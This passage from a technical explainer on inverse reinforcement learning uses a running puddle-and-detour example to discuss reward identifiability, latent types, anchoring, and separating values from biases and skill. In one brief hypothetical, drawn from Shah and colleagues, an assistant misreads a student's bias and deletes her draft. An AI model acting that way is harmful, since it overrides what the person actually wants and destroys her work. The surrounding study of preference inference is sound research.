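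Using individual labels to estimate the share of each type in the population adds another error. Of the 2,000 walkers, 1,076 detoured at least twice, so labelling each walker with the more probable type puts 54 per cent in type A. Averaging the walkers' type posteriors gives the correct figure of 50 per cent.

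## From a type's behaviour to its reward function

Suppose the observer has recovered each type's policy exactly and now wants to infer its reward function. At the original fork, both paths lead to the same place, so she only has to assume a value for the rationality parameter $\beta$. Usually, though, different actions lead to different places, so a choice reflects a mix of what a person wants now and what they want later.

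Suppose the detour now comes out by the river, while the straight path comes out on a road. Type A walkers still detour 90 per cent of the time, so with $\beta = 1$ the gap in $Q$ is still 2.20. Let the discount factor $\gamma$ be 0.9. These walkers may dislike the puddle by 2.20 and have no preference between the two routes home. Or they may slightly enjoy splashing, with a reward gap of −0.50, but value the walk home by the river 3 more than the walk by the road, since $-0.50 + 0.9 \times 3 = 2.20$.

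We cannot tell the two explanations apart from walks past this fork, however many we observe, but they predict different behaviour if the council reroutes the detour so that it also comes out on the road. Type A walkers would still detour 90 per cent of the time under the first explanation, but only 38 per cent of the time under the second.

### One free number for every state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the reward functions that fit a given policy. In their version of the Boltzmann model, called entropy-regularised, the value of a state allows for the person's own future randomness:

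$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

The policy is $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$ divided by the sum inside this logarithm, so $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Substituting the definition of $Q$ and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

But any function $V$ gives a reward that produces the observed behaviour. Suppose the observer picks an arbitrary number for each state and computes $r$ from this formula. Then $Q(s,a)$ is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a \mid s) + V(s)$. Because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, putting this $Q$ into the equation for $V$ returns the numbers she picked. That equation has only one solution for a given reward, so her numbers are the values under $r$, and a person with that reward would behave exactly as observed.

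Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions there are $|S||A|$ rewards to find, but the policy has only $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent probabilities, which leaves one free number per state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that we cannot infer rewards from behaviour for situations the person never reaches.

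Setting $V$ to zero everywhere gives the simplest reward that fits, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a \mid s)$. As Rawat and Rust point out, a reward built this way fits any behaviour perfectly, so a perfect fit is not evidence that a reward is the true one.

The terms in $V$ are an example of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. These terms add $V(s)$ to the person's reward for her current state and subtract $\gamma V(s')$ for the next one. Along a trajectory, each subtracted term cancels the term added at the next step, so her total discounted reward changes by $V$ of the starting state, whatever she does.

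The penalty and the bonus cancel only if the penalty matches where the walker goes. Compared with the first explanation of type A, the second subtracts 2.70 from the reward for taking the detour and adds 3 to the reward for reaching the river. After the council reroutes the path, the fitted reward for the detour still includes the penalty, but walkers never reach the river, so they don't get the bonus. Shaping is therefore harmless in the original environment but can be badly misleading in a new one.

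In economics, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) had already shown in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that exactly one set of utilities fits the data once the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the taste shocks, and the current and future utility of one reference option. Different assumptions give different utilities that fit equally well.

With only the discount factor and the shocks fixed, the data still determine how a person compares certain plans. For example, they show how much more she values taking some option today and the reference option tomorrow than taking the reference option on both days, if she chooses freely after that, but not how much of the difference comes from today's reward.

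### Watching the same reward in a second setting

Rerouting the path so that both ways lead to the road would settle the question about type A, because the new log-odds would equal the puddle gap. If type A walkers then detoured 38 per cent of the time, the gap would be −0.50, and the river would be worth $(2.20 + 0.50)/0.9 = 3$.

A difference in patience can do the same job. Suppose another walker has the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5, and that the journey ends with the walk home. Write $g$ for the puddle gap and $w$ for how much better the river is than the road. If she detours 73 per cent of the time, her log-odds are 1.00, so

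$$g + 0.9w = 2.20, \qquad g + 0.5w = 1.00$$

The solution is $w = 3$ and $g = -0.50$.

Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two people share a reward function but have different discount factors, or act in environments with different enough dynamics, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. Behaviour can't reveal the constant, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change anyone's choices.

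What counts as "differently enough" is hard to judge by eye. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. Write $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ for the tables of transition probabilities under action $a$ in the two environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_{|A|}} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1$$

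There are $2|S|$ unknowns, one value per state for each person, and the missing 1 corresponds to the constant. In a grid of 100 squares, it was enough to watch two experts, one whose moves went astray 20 per cent of the time and one whose moves went astray 40 per cent of the time. Changing only the discount factor also worked.

Passing this test does not guarantee a usable estimate. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.1 in the difference between the two walkers' log-odds changes the estimated value of the river by 0.25. With factors of 0.9 and 0.85, the same error changes it by 2.

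With a deadline, one person's behaviour can provide a comparison that would otherwise require two people, because she weighs the future differently with three steps left than with thirty. Cao and colleagues show that her changing behaviour can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time, the analyst knows what the final state is worth to her, and her actions lead to sufficiently varied paths. The stable reward is essential, since Magnac and Thesmar find that when utilities can change from period to period, a known final date falls far short of identifying them.

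Some rewards cannot be identified however many people the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward is never identifiable when part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. When it rains, an observer can learn how much walkers mind puddles by watching whether they go round them, but not how much they mind the rain itself, because none of their choices affects it.

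### Restricting the reward and adding weaker experts

The analyst can also rule out some rewards in advance. Rolland and colleagues tried this on a standard model of a firm's investment, in which productivity varies on its own. They could not identify the reward from two firms facing different amounts of random variation. But once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), they recovered all three weights exactly.

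Another common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state and not on the action. Cao and colleagues show that the data can contradict this restriction, because it usually leaves more equations than unknowns. At the original fork, for instance, both ways lead to the same place, so a reward that ignored the action would predict detours on half of all crossings, and neither type detours at that rate. A restriction that passes such a test is more credible than one that can't be tested, though it may still be wrong.

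People who perform worse are a third source of information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) combines one perfect expert with several weaker ones, and assumes that the analyst knows a limit on how much reward each weaker expert loses. Suppose a perfect expert always detours. Her behaviour shows only that the detour is at least as good as the puddle. If a weaker expert always goes straight through the puddle and loses at most 0.5 per crossing, the detour must be between 0 and 0.5 better than the puddle.

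These limits apply only to actions that the weaker experts take and the perfect expert avoids. They do not restrict the free number in each state, so we could not use them to tell whether type A walkers care about the puddle or the river.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not assume a perfect expert. Its method keeps every reward under which no demonstrator loses more than their declared limit. If the demonstrators are varied enough, the truly best policy is optimal or nearly so under every remaining reward, even if nobody came close to following it. But a constant reward is never ruled out, so the analyst still needs a rule for choosing among the remaining rewards. A limit on losses also needs a unit, so the method requires rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1.

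### Can one type stand in for another?

All the methods that compare several people assume that they share one reward function. Types that differ in their rewards break this assumption, and the data may give no warning. Suppose an analyst treats types A and B at the river fork as patient and impatient people with the same reward, using discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. The two equations become

$$g + 0.9w = 2.20, \qquad g + 0.5w = -1.39$$

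They have a solution, with $w = 8.96$ and $g = -5.87$. The analyst would conclude that everyone likes puddles and likes the river even more. This reward reproduces both policies perfectly, but perhaps type A actually dislikes puddles, type B likes them, and neither cares about the river.

If types differ only in patience, comparing their behaviour can help identify the reward they share. The results above assume that the analyst knows the discount factors, but Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues in which the analyst infers both the factors and the shared reward from the behaviour of experts with different planning horizons.

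Otherwise, the natural second expert is another member of the same type, or the same person in a new situation. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert while the environment changes. If the observer follows the same walkers before and after the council reroutes the path, she can solve for each type's reward separately, provided the change does not alter what the walkers want.

Inferring the types' rewards is harder when different parks have different walkers, because the observer has to match the types across parks. Suppose the two types detour 90 and 20 per cent of the time in a park where the detour leads to the river, and 38 and 20 per cent of the time in a park where both ways lead to a road. If the same type has the higher rate in both parks, that type values the river at 3 and the other is indifferent to it. If the type with the higher rate in the first park has the lower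 rate in the second, it values the river at about 4 and the other type values it at about −1. Both pairings fit the detour rates perfectly. With more than two actions per state, there are more equations than unknowns, so a wrong pairing will often have no solution and the observer can rule it out.

### Different types, different scales

For one type, the ambiguity is a nuisance that better data can reduce. Comparing types is harder, because each type $k$ has its own value function and its own rationality parameter:

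$$r_k(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta_k}\log \pi_k(a \mid s) + V_k(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V_k(s')$$

At the river fork, the observer could attribute type A's choices to the puddle and type B's to the walk home, and then report that type A minds puddles much more. That difference would come entirely from her choice of $V_A$ and $V_B$.

The scale is a problem even at the original fork, where the value functions cancel. Behaviour determines only the gap multiplied by $\beta$, and so far both types have had $\beta = 1$. If type B walkers are less careful and have $\beta = 0.5$, their gap is $-1.39/0.5 = -2.77$, though they still detour 20 per cent of the time. The average gap across the two equally common types then changes from positive to negative.

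| $\beta$ for type B | Type B's gap | Type B's detour rate | Average gap, with type A at 2.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.69 | 20% | +0.75 |
| 1 | −1.39 | 20% | +0.41 |
| 0.63 | −2.20 | 20% | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | −2.77 | 20% | −0.29 |

If the council can keep only one path and goes by the average gap, it should keep the detour in the first two rows and the straight path in the last. All four rows predict the same records, so observing more walkers cannot help. Observing them in more parks cannot help either, because doubling all of type B's rewards and halving their $\beta$ leaves their predicted behaviour unchanged in every environment.

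Using $\beta = 1$ for everyone assumes that all types are equally careful. Stretching each type's rewards to the same range assumes instead that the best and worst outcomes are equally far apart for every type. The gaps would then be 1 and −1, and the council would face a tie.

An observer can find the scale by adding a reward of known size, but only by assuming that it is worth the same to both types. Suppose the council pays walkers to detour, and the payment is worth 1 to each of them. Type B's detour rate would rise to 40 per cent if their $\beta$ is 1, but only to 29 per cent if it is 0.5, so the observer could tell which value is right. But if the payment is worth 2 to type B walkers, perhaps because they are poorer, a $\beta$ of 0.5 also gives 40 per cent. The experiment measures each type's rewards in money, but not how much money matters to each type.

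### A shared zero point

A partial solution is to fix the reward of one action for every type, which economists call an anchor or normalisation. In *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) build anchors into adversarial IRL, which trains a reward network as part of a classifier. They apply the anchored method to 15 months of reading and payment records from a platform that sells fiction in instalments. The *AIRL-Het* implementation in the econirl software shows how the method works in a model where a reader can read the next instalment, wait, or quit for good.

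For each type $k$, the score inside the classifier has a reward part $g_k$ and a shaping part $h_k$:

$$f_k(s,a,s') = g_k(s,a) + \gamma h_k(s') - h_k(s)$$

The method sets the reward for quitting to zero in every state. It also sets the shaping function to zero in the state that a reader enters on quitting and never leaves. An EM loop assigns readers to types and refits each type's reward under these two constraints.

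The general formula for the reward shows why this works. Quitting has a reward of zero and leads to a state worth zero, so for quitting the formula reduces to

$$0 = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi_k(\text{quit} \mid s) + V_k(s)$$

The value of each state is therefore $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi_k(\text{quit} \mid s)$, so readers quit less often when a story is worth more to them. Suppose a type quits 5 per cent of the time and reads on 60 per cent of the time at one chapter, then quits 10 per cent of the time at the next. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the two chapters are worth 3.00 and 2.30. The reward for reading on is then uniquely determined as $\log 0.6 + 3.00 - 0.9 \times 2.30 = 0.41$.

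The assumed reward for quitting is what makes people's utilities identifiable. Magnac and Thesmar show that having a state people never leave does not by itself help identify those utilities.

The effect of a wrong anchor depends on the kind of error. Suppose the method sets the value of quitting to 0, but quitting is worth 5 to one type because those readers have other books they would enjoy. Every state of the story is then worth 5 more to them than the method infers, and each instalment they read or wait for is worth $5 - 0.9 \times 5 = 0.5$ more. Predictions for that type stay correct even if the platform changes how long readers wait, as long as quitting remains the only way to leave. But comparisons between types are wrong, because the method understates this type's enjoyment of every instalment.

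Predictions can also fail if the value of quitting varies from chapter to chapter. For example, quitting just after a cliffhanger may be more frustrating than quitting at the end of a story. The error then, like the charge for the rerouted detour, stops cancelling out once the platform changes which chapters follow which.

Even a correct anchor gives the types a common zero but no common unit. The software sets the unit by fixing the size of the taste shocks at the same value for all types, which amounts to giving every type the same $\beta$. Magnac and Thesmar also make extra assumptions in their own model with two hidden types. They set the utility of the reference option to zero for both types and, to identify the utilities, assume that the types differ by the same amount in every state.

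In a simulation with two types and 61 states, the software assigned 89.5 per cent of trajectories to the right type. It then predicted how each type would respond to three changes. The worst loss from acting on the fitted rewards was 0.007 when an action disappeared and 0.015 when the rewards changed, but 0.119 when the transition probabilities changed. The simulation satisfied the model's assumptions, including the anchors, so errors could be larger with real readers.

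Lee, Sudhir and Wang found two main types on the fiction platform, readers who pay and readers who wait. Their model predicts that free access can lead a reader to buy more later, and that changing the delays can shift readers towards paying. These predictions depend more on the anchors than the division into two types does, because that division is already visible in the readers' behaviour.

### Which uses survive the ambiguity

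An analyst who wants to predict what a type will do in the same environment can use any of the fitting rewards, since they all give the same policy. Their predictions also match when a known reward is added to some actions, because the shaping terms still cancel as long as people move between states in the same way. For instance, both explanations of type A predict the same response to a toll on the detour, provided the analyst knows what the toll is worth to type A walkers in units of their reward.

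Rolland and colleagues show that predictions for a new environment are safe exactly when watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. Their example is a grid where wind pushes the traveller about. The wind changes by itself, so the full reward is not identifiable. After watching experts in four wind conditions, however, the researchers could find the best policy for a wind pattern they had not seen.

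When the condition fails, the analyst has to choose among rewards that fit equally well but imply different behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods into three groups. Some pick any reward that fits, with no assurance that it is right. Others choose the policy whose worst possible loss is smallest, which can be too cautious and hard to compute. A third group minimises the average loss over the rewards that fit.

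A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so the policy that does best on average is also the best one for the average reward, or centroid. Suppose an assistant has to choose a path for a type A walker after the rerouting, and considers both explanations equally likely. The average puddle gap is $(2.20 - 0.50)/2 = 0.85$, so the assistant should choose the detour. The walker loses 0.50 by taking the detour if the second explanation is true, but she would lose 2.20 by going through the puddle if the first is true.

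The average depends on how the analyst weights the candidates. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen any behaviour. They propose weights that avoid this bias and derive a formula for the resulting centroid.

A centroid is a reasonable basis for acting on behalf of one type, but it adds no evidence about what that type wants. It is a poor basis for comparing types, because its size depends partly on bounds the analyst sets. The rewards that fit a policy have no upper limit, so she has to set bounds before she can average them.

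## Telling different values from different errors and beliefs

The rewards in the previous section are right only if the Boltzmann model correctly describes how people turn wants into actions. Suppose every walker dislikes wet feet by 3.6 and the extra length of the detour by 1.4. A walker who sees the puddle has a gap of 2.2 in favour of the detour, so she takes it 90 per cent of the time. A walker who doesn't notice puddles sees only that the detour is longer, so her gap is −1.4 and she takes it 20 per cent of the time.

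These two walkers want the same things, but they produce the same records as type A and type B. A latent-type model would correctly find two types but wrongly infer that one of them doesn't mind wet feet.

### What else can differ between types

Nearly every part of the choice model can vary by type:

$$\pi_k(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta_k Q_k(s,a)}}{\sum_{a' \in A_k(s)} e^{\beta_k Q_k(s,a')}}, \qquad Q_k(s,a) = r_k(s,a) + \gamma_k \sum_{s'} \hat T_k(s' \mid s,a)\,V_k(s')$$

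Here $\hat T_k$ is what a person of type $k$ expects her actions to lead to, and $A_k(s)$ is the set of actions available to her. A difference in the rationality parameter $\beta_k$ alone cannot explain type B, but a difference in any one of the other parts can.

| What differs | Part of the formula | Explanation of type B | Better path for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | $r_k$ | Does not mind wet feet | Straight |
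| Skill | $\hat T_k$, accurate | Can jump the puddle | Straight |
| False belief | $\hat T_k$, inaccurate | Does not notice the puddle | Detour |
| Short-sightedness | $\gamma_k$ | Ignores discomfort that comes later | Detour, if later discomfort counts in full |
| Options | $A_k(s)$ | Often pushes a pram, and the detour has steps | Detour, if it had a ramp |

Skill, belief and short-sightedness all affect the gap in the same way. If $w$ is how much a walker dislikes wet feet, her gap is $wx - 1.4$, where $x$ is her chance of getting wet (skill), the chance she thinks she has (belief), or the weight she gives to discomfort an hour from now (short-sightedness). We can infer only the product $wx$ from the records, and for type B it is zero. The pram works differently. If she has it on seven days in nine and detours only on the other two, 90 per cent of the time, her overall rate is again 20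 per cent.

A navigation app that sends an inattentive walker through the puddle leaves her 2.2 worse off at every crossing. If she doesn't mind wet feet and the app sends her around, she is 1.4 worse off. The type A walkers, who detour, could also be the ones with a false belief. If the puddle is too shallow to wet anyone's feet, everybody is better off going straight.

### Planners and rewards

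Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the problem in its most general form. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of her skills, beliefs and biases. An observer who knows her policy $\pi$ perfectly knows only that $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function satisfies this equation for some planner, because a planner can return $\pi$ whatever reward it is given.

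Watching the same person in a second environment, which reduced the ambiguity about her reward in the previous section, doesn't help here because $\pi$ already covers every situation she could be in. The possible harm is also large, since whatever an assistant does, some reward function consistent with her behaviour makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

The obvious reply is that a planner which ignores rewards is a silly explanation, and that we should prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the complexity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. They find that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

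- The person wants nothing, and her planner returns $\pi$ regardless.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Given the simplest planner-reward pair that fits her behaviour, a little extra code can compute $\pi$ by applying the planner to the reward. A little more code turns $\pi$ into any of the three explanations above, so none of them can be much more complex than the simplest pair.

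A person who minimises $-R$ behaves identically to one who maximises $R$, and describing her takes only a couple of extra minus signs. Simplicity is therefore not enough to determine whether type A walkers hate wet feet and avoid them skilfully, or love wet feet and consistently fail to get them.

What counts as "a little extra code" depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, although "reasonable" has no agreed definition. This seems a small assumption, because finding a maximum and changing a sign are short operations in any language people use.

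They only conjecture that the true explanation is *more* complex than the absurd ones. In support, they point out that a full account of human bias would have to include details such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also cite evidence that people disagree about which choices are rational and sometimes change their own minds. But many biases may be sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time, in which case the true planner could be simpler than it looks. Even then, its mirror image would be almost as simple, so an assistant could not use simplicity to decide whether to maximise a reward or minimise it.

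Inferring values may still be possible given this result, but an analyst has to assume something about how people plan or what they want that she can't learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The Boltzmann model with a positive $\beta$ is one example.

### Whether a population of types helps

Armstrong and Mindermann consider one person. With several types, the outcome depends on what the types share.

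If each type has its own planner and its own reward, the analyst can explain each type separately, so the numbers of possible explanations multiply. Mirror images alone give two explanations for each type, which makes four combinations for two types and 1,024 for ten.

If all types share a planner, it cannot be one that ignores rewards. Such a planner would give every type the same policy, but types A and B behave differently. The mirror image must also apply to both types or neither, which leaves two combinations instead of four. But a planner that takes the highest immediate reward still fits if each type's reward is constructed to match its behavior. The assumption of a shared planner also fails when types differ in skill or belief.

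The analyst could equally assume that all types share a reward and differ in their planners, which also fits any data. Neither assumption is much simpler, because both explanations can amount to storing the two policies and adding a few lines of code. The analyst therefore needs something other than fit or simplicity to decide whether people want different things or make different mistakes.

### Writing the biases down

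One approach is to list the likely biases and infer both which of them a person has and what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+hd)$ of its full value.

Hyperbolic discounting makes people change their plans. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to a woman, a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 16, and $h = 1$. When she is three steps from the doughnut shop and five from the café, the doughnut counts for $10/4 = 2.5$ and the meal for $16/6 = 2.7$, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts for 10 and the meal for $16/3 = 5.3$, so she goes in.

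A "naive" person takes the shorter route past the doughnut shop because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind and stop there. A "sophisticated" person foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The model describes each person by her beliefs, her utilities, how strongly she discounts, how randomly she acts, and whether her type is naive, sophisticated or non-discounting. Bayes' rule gives a joint posterior over all of these.

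In one test, a fictional person went to a doughnut shop twice and to a café once, taking the longer route on the café trip. A model without discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, because the longer route suggested that she was avoiding temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent also thought she preferred the café. That share is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, which weakens the agreement as evidence. Because the person was fictional, the test compares the model with onlookers' opinions rather than anyone's actual preferences.

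Other experiments by Evans and colleagues show how much people's explanations depend on background knowledge. People who saw a single trip and knew nothing else about the walker mostly explained it by her preferences or false beliefs. The researchers told another group that she knew the area and showed them earlier trips to the café. That group rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation.

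A bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer, if the observer knows what the bias is. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so her path doesn't reveal which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

A wrong guess about the bias can be worse than no guess. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) imagine a student who starts a paper a month early but underestimates how long it will take, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An assistant that wrongly attributed her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

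### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of guessing it. They trained a neural network to take a map and a reward function and output a policy, then used it to infer rewards from observed policies. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they needed further assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that the analyst knows the true reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

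The method was tested on twelve simulated demonstrators in random grid worlds. Six chose actions without noise: an optimal planner, a naive discounter, a sophisticated discounter, one that planned only a few steps ahead, one that was too confident that its moves would succeed, and one that was not confident enough. The other six were noisy versions of these. The first three columns of the table show the reward an optimal planner earned using the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column shows how often each method predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved.

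| Planner used to infer the reward | All twelve | Optimal | Optimal with noise | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal choice | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 | 61.3 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann choice | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 | 59.8 |
| Network, learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 | 62.0 |
| Network, learned from an optimal starting point | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 63.6 |
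| Network, learned from a random starting point | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
| Exact planner, no network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 | 25.7 |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming one. Shah and colleagues were still pessimistic, because replacing an exact planner with a neural network hurt performance more than the learning helped. Their results support this only for demonstrators without noise, and real people are noisy. The exact planner did better than the learned ones on all six noiseless demonstrators but failed badly on several of the noisy ones.

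The most important result is in the last column. The network that started from a random point predicted actions better than any other method for all twelve demonstrators, but its inferred rewards were almost worthless. Presumably the planner had learned to predict behaviour without much help from the reward. The exact planner inferred excellent rewards but predicted actions poorly. Several studies in earlier sections used held-out predictions to check their types. Such a check can show that a model describes people's behaviour well, but not that it has correctly separated their values from their mistakes.

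The assumption that everyone plans alike across tasks is also harder to defend for a population. The analyst would need tasks with known rewards for each type, such as a race, where she can safely assume that everyone wants to finish quickly.

### One goal, different levels of skill

Most latent-type models let rewards vary and treat everybody as equally competent. Many robotics researchers do the reverse, because the people who train a robot usually have the same goal and differ in how well they achieve it. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that there is one optimal policy $\pi^*$, and that person $i$ follows it with probability $\xi_i(s)$ and otherwise acts at random:

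$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \xi_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1 - \xi_i(s)}{|A|}$$

A person's expertise $\xi_i(s)$ can depend on the situation, so one person may be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming. The method learns the optimal policy and everyone's expertise together, without labels for who is skilled.

Estimating expertise worked well where the goal was clear. Six people of varying ability steered a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. The learned policy succeeded 66.4 per cent of the time on average across seven combinations of these operators, compared with 61.6 per cent for the best method that ignored expertise. In chess endgames, the estimated expertise of five groups of players followed the same order as their ratings.

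The same model can't fit both types of walker, because mixing an optimal policy with random choice never moves a detour rate to the other side of 50 per cent. The likelihood is highest when the model treats the detour as optimal, type A as skilled, and type B as people who choose at random. This may be unfair to type B, since the model rates type A as expert only because its members are more consistent. Beliaev and colleagues list the restriction to random errors among the limits of their method.

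Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, allow for systematic errors as well. Each person acts on the true reward plus a personal deviation, with her own rationality parameter:

$$r_i(s,a) = r(s,a) + \varepsilon_i(s,a)$$

Apart from a weight, this is the formula that Chen, Paleja and colleagues used to separate a shared task from personal style. They treated the extra term as something the person wanted, whereas here it is a mistake. With equal $\beta$ and a small penalty on the deviations, both methods split the walkers' gaps into the same mild shared preference for the detour and the same equal and opposite personal parts. An assistant should send type B walkers straight on if the personal parts are tastes, but by the detour if they are errors.

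Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the likelihood alone doesn't prevent the method from setting the shared reward to zero and attributing everything to the deviations. The penalty prevents this, but the "true" reward then depends on how many people belong to each type, as the common task did. If two-thirds of the walkers were type B, the method would treat type A as mistaken.

In simulated grid worlds, the method earned 30 per cent more reward on average than ordinary IRL. The simulated errors were random and averaged zero, so pooling enough people would cancel them out. Pooling does not remove an error most people share, such as failing to notice the same puddle. The deviations can also reflect differences that are neither tastes nor errors. When the researchers combined simulated Atari games with recordings of skilled human players, the two sources differed partly because the human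 recordings came from screenshots with different colours and timing.

### What a wrong assumption costs

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, measured the loss from misjudging people's expertise. Their simulated people steered a robot through areas with different traffic rules, and varied in how much they cared about each rule and how reliably they chose well. The researchers fixed the total size of the preference weights, so the scale was assumed rather than inferred. When they inferred preferences and expertise together, the loss from acting on the inferred preferences was close to zero. When they deliberately assumed the wrong level of expertise, the loss was about 100 times larger.

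Assuming the wrong preferences also led to wrong estimates of expertise, so a skilled person with unusual goals could look like a beginner. These effects came from large errors, in simulations where everyone followed the assumed choice model. Shah and colleagues' results suggest what can happen when people don't follow it. When the demonstrator was merely noisy, assuming optimal choice reduced the reward from 87 per cent of the maximum to 8.5 per cent.

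Kim and colleagues use declared limits on each demonstrator's losses instead of a choice model. They construct data sets in which likelihood-based methods stay wrong by a fixed amount, while the set of rewards that satisfy the limits becomes arbitrarily accurate. But the limits have to be correct, and all demonstrators have to share one true reward.

For the walkers, the limits the analyst declares largely determine the answer. If she declares that type A loses at most 0.1 per crossing and type B at most 0.5, the shared gap must be between −0.11 and 0.63, which mostly favours the detour. If she swaps the two limits, it must be between −0.50 and 0.13, which mostly favours going straight. A gap of zero satisfies any limits, so she would never learn from the method that the two types want different things.

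Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, need no declared limits. They treat each person's data as a mixture of one optimal and one suboptimal policy, in unknown proportions. The suboptimal policy can be systematic, unlike random error, so the model fits both types of walker exactly. It fits equally well with the labels "optimal" and "suboptimal" swapped, so they ask an expert to judge a few examples to identify the optimal policy. They could not assume that the more common policy was optimal, because in their hardest test only 5 to 15 per cent of each demonstrator's data was. This method works for robot control, which an expert can judge, but there are no experts on whether other people should mind wet feet.

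### Evidence that can separate the explanations

Changing what type B walkers know or can do might settle whether they have different values, but more records of the same kind will not. The table shows how often they would take the detour after each of four changes. The council could put up a sign describing the puddle, add a ramp to the detour, or let the puddle grow too wide to jump. It could also describe the puddle to walkers the night before and let them choose a path then, when wet feet and extra distance are both in the future. The last column assumes that a short-sighted walker choosing the night before gives wet feet and extra distance their full weight.

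| Explanation of type B | Sign | Ramp | Wider puddle | Choice the night before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not mind wet feet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Does not notice the puddle | 90% | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Can jump it | 20% | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Ignores later discomfort | 20% | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Often pushes a pram | 20% | 90% | 20% | 20% |

Every row is different, so if only one explanation is true, the four changes together identify it, and they can do so quickly. If a type B walker detours the first time she passes the sign, the odds that she had not noticed the puddle, as opposed to not minding it, rise by a factor of $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$. If she goes straight, they fall by a factor of 8.

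Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to this experiment, because a person's response to a sign is also part of her policy. Perhaps she doesn't mind wet feet and just obeys signs. The experiment is informative only if people use accurate information to get what they want, but that is a much weaker assumption than Boltzmann choice with correct beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his is better. They note that in practice we could find out which by watching what she does when she knows his cards.

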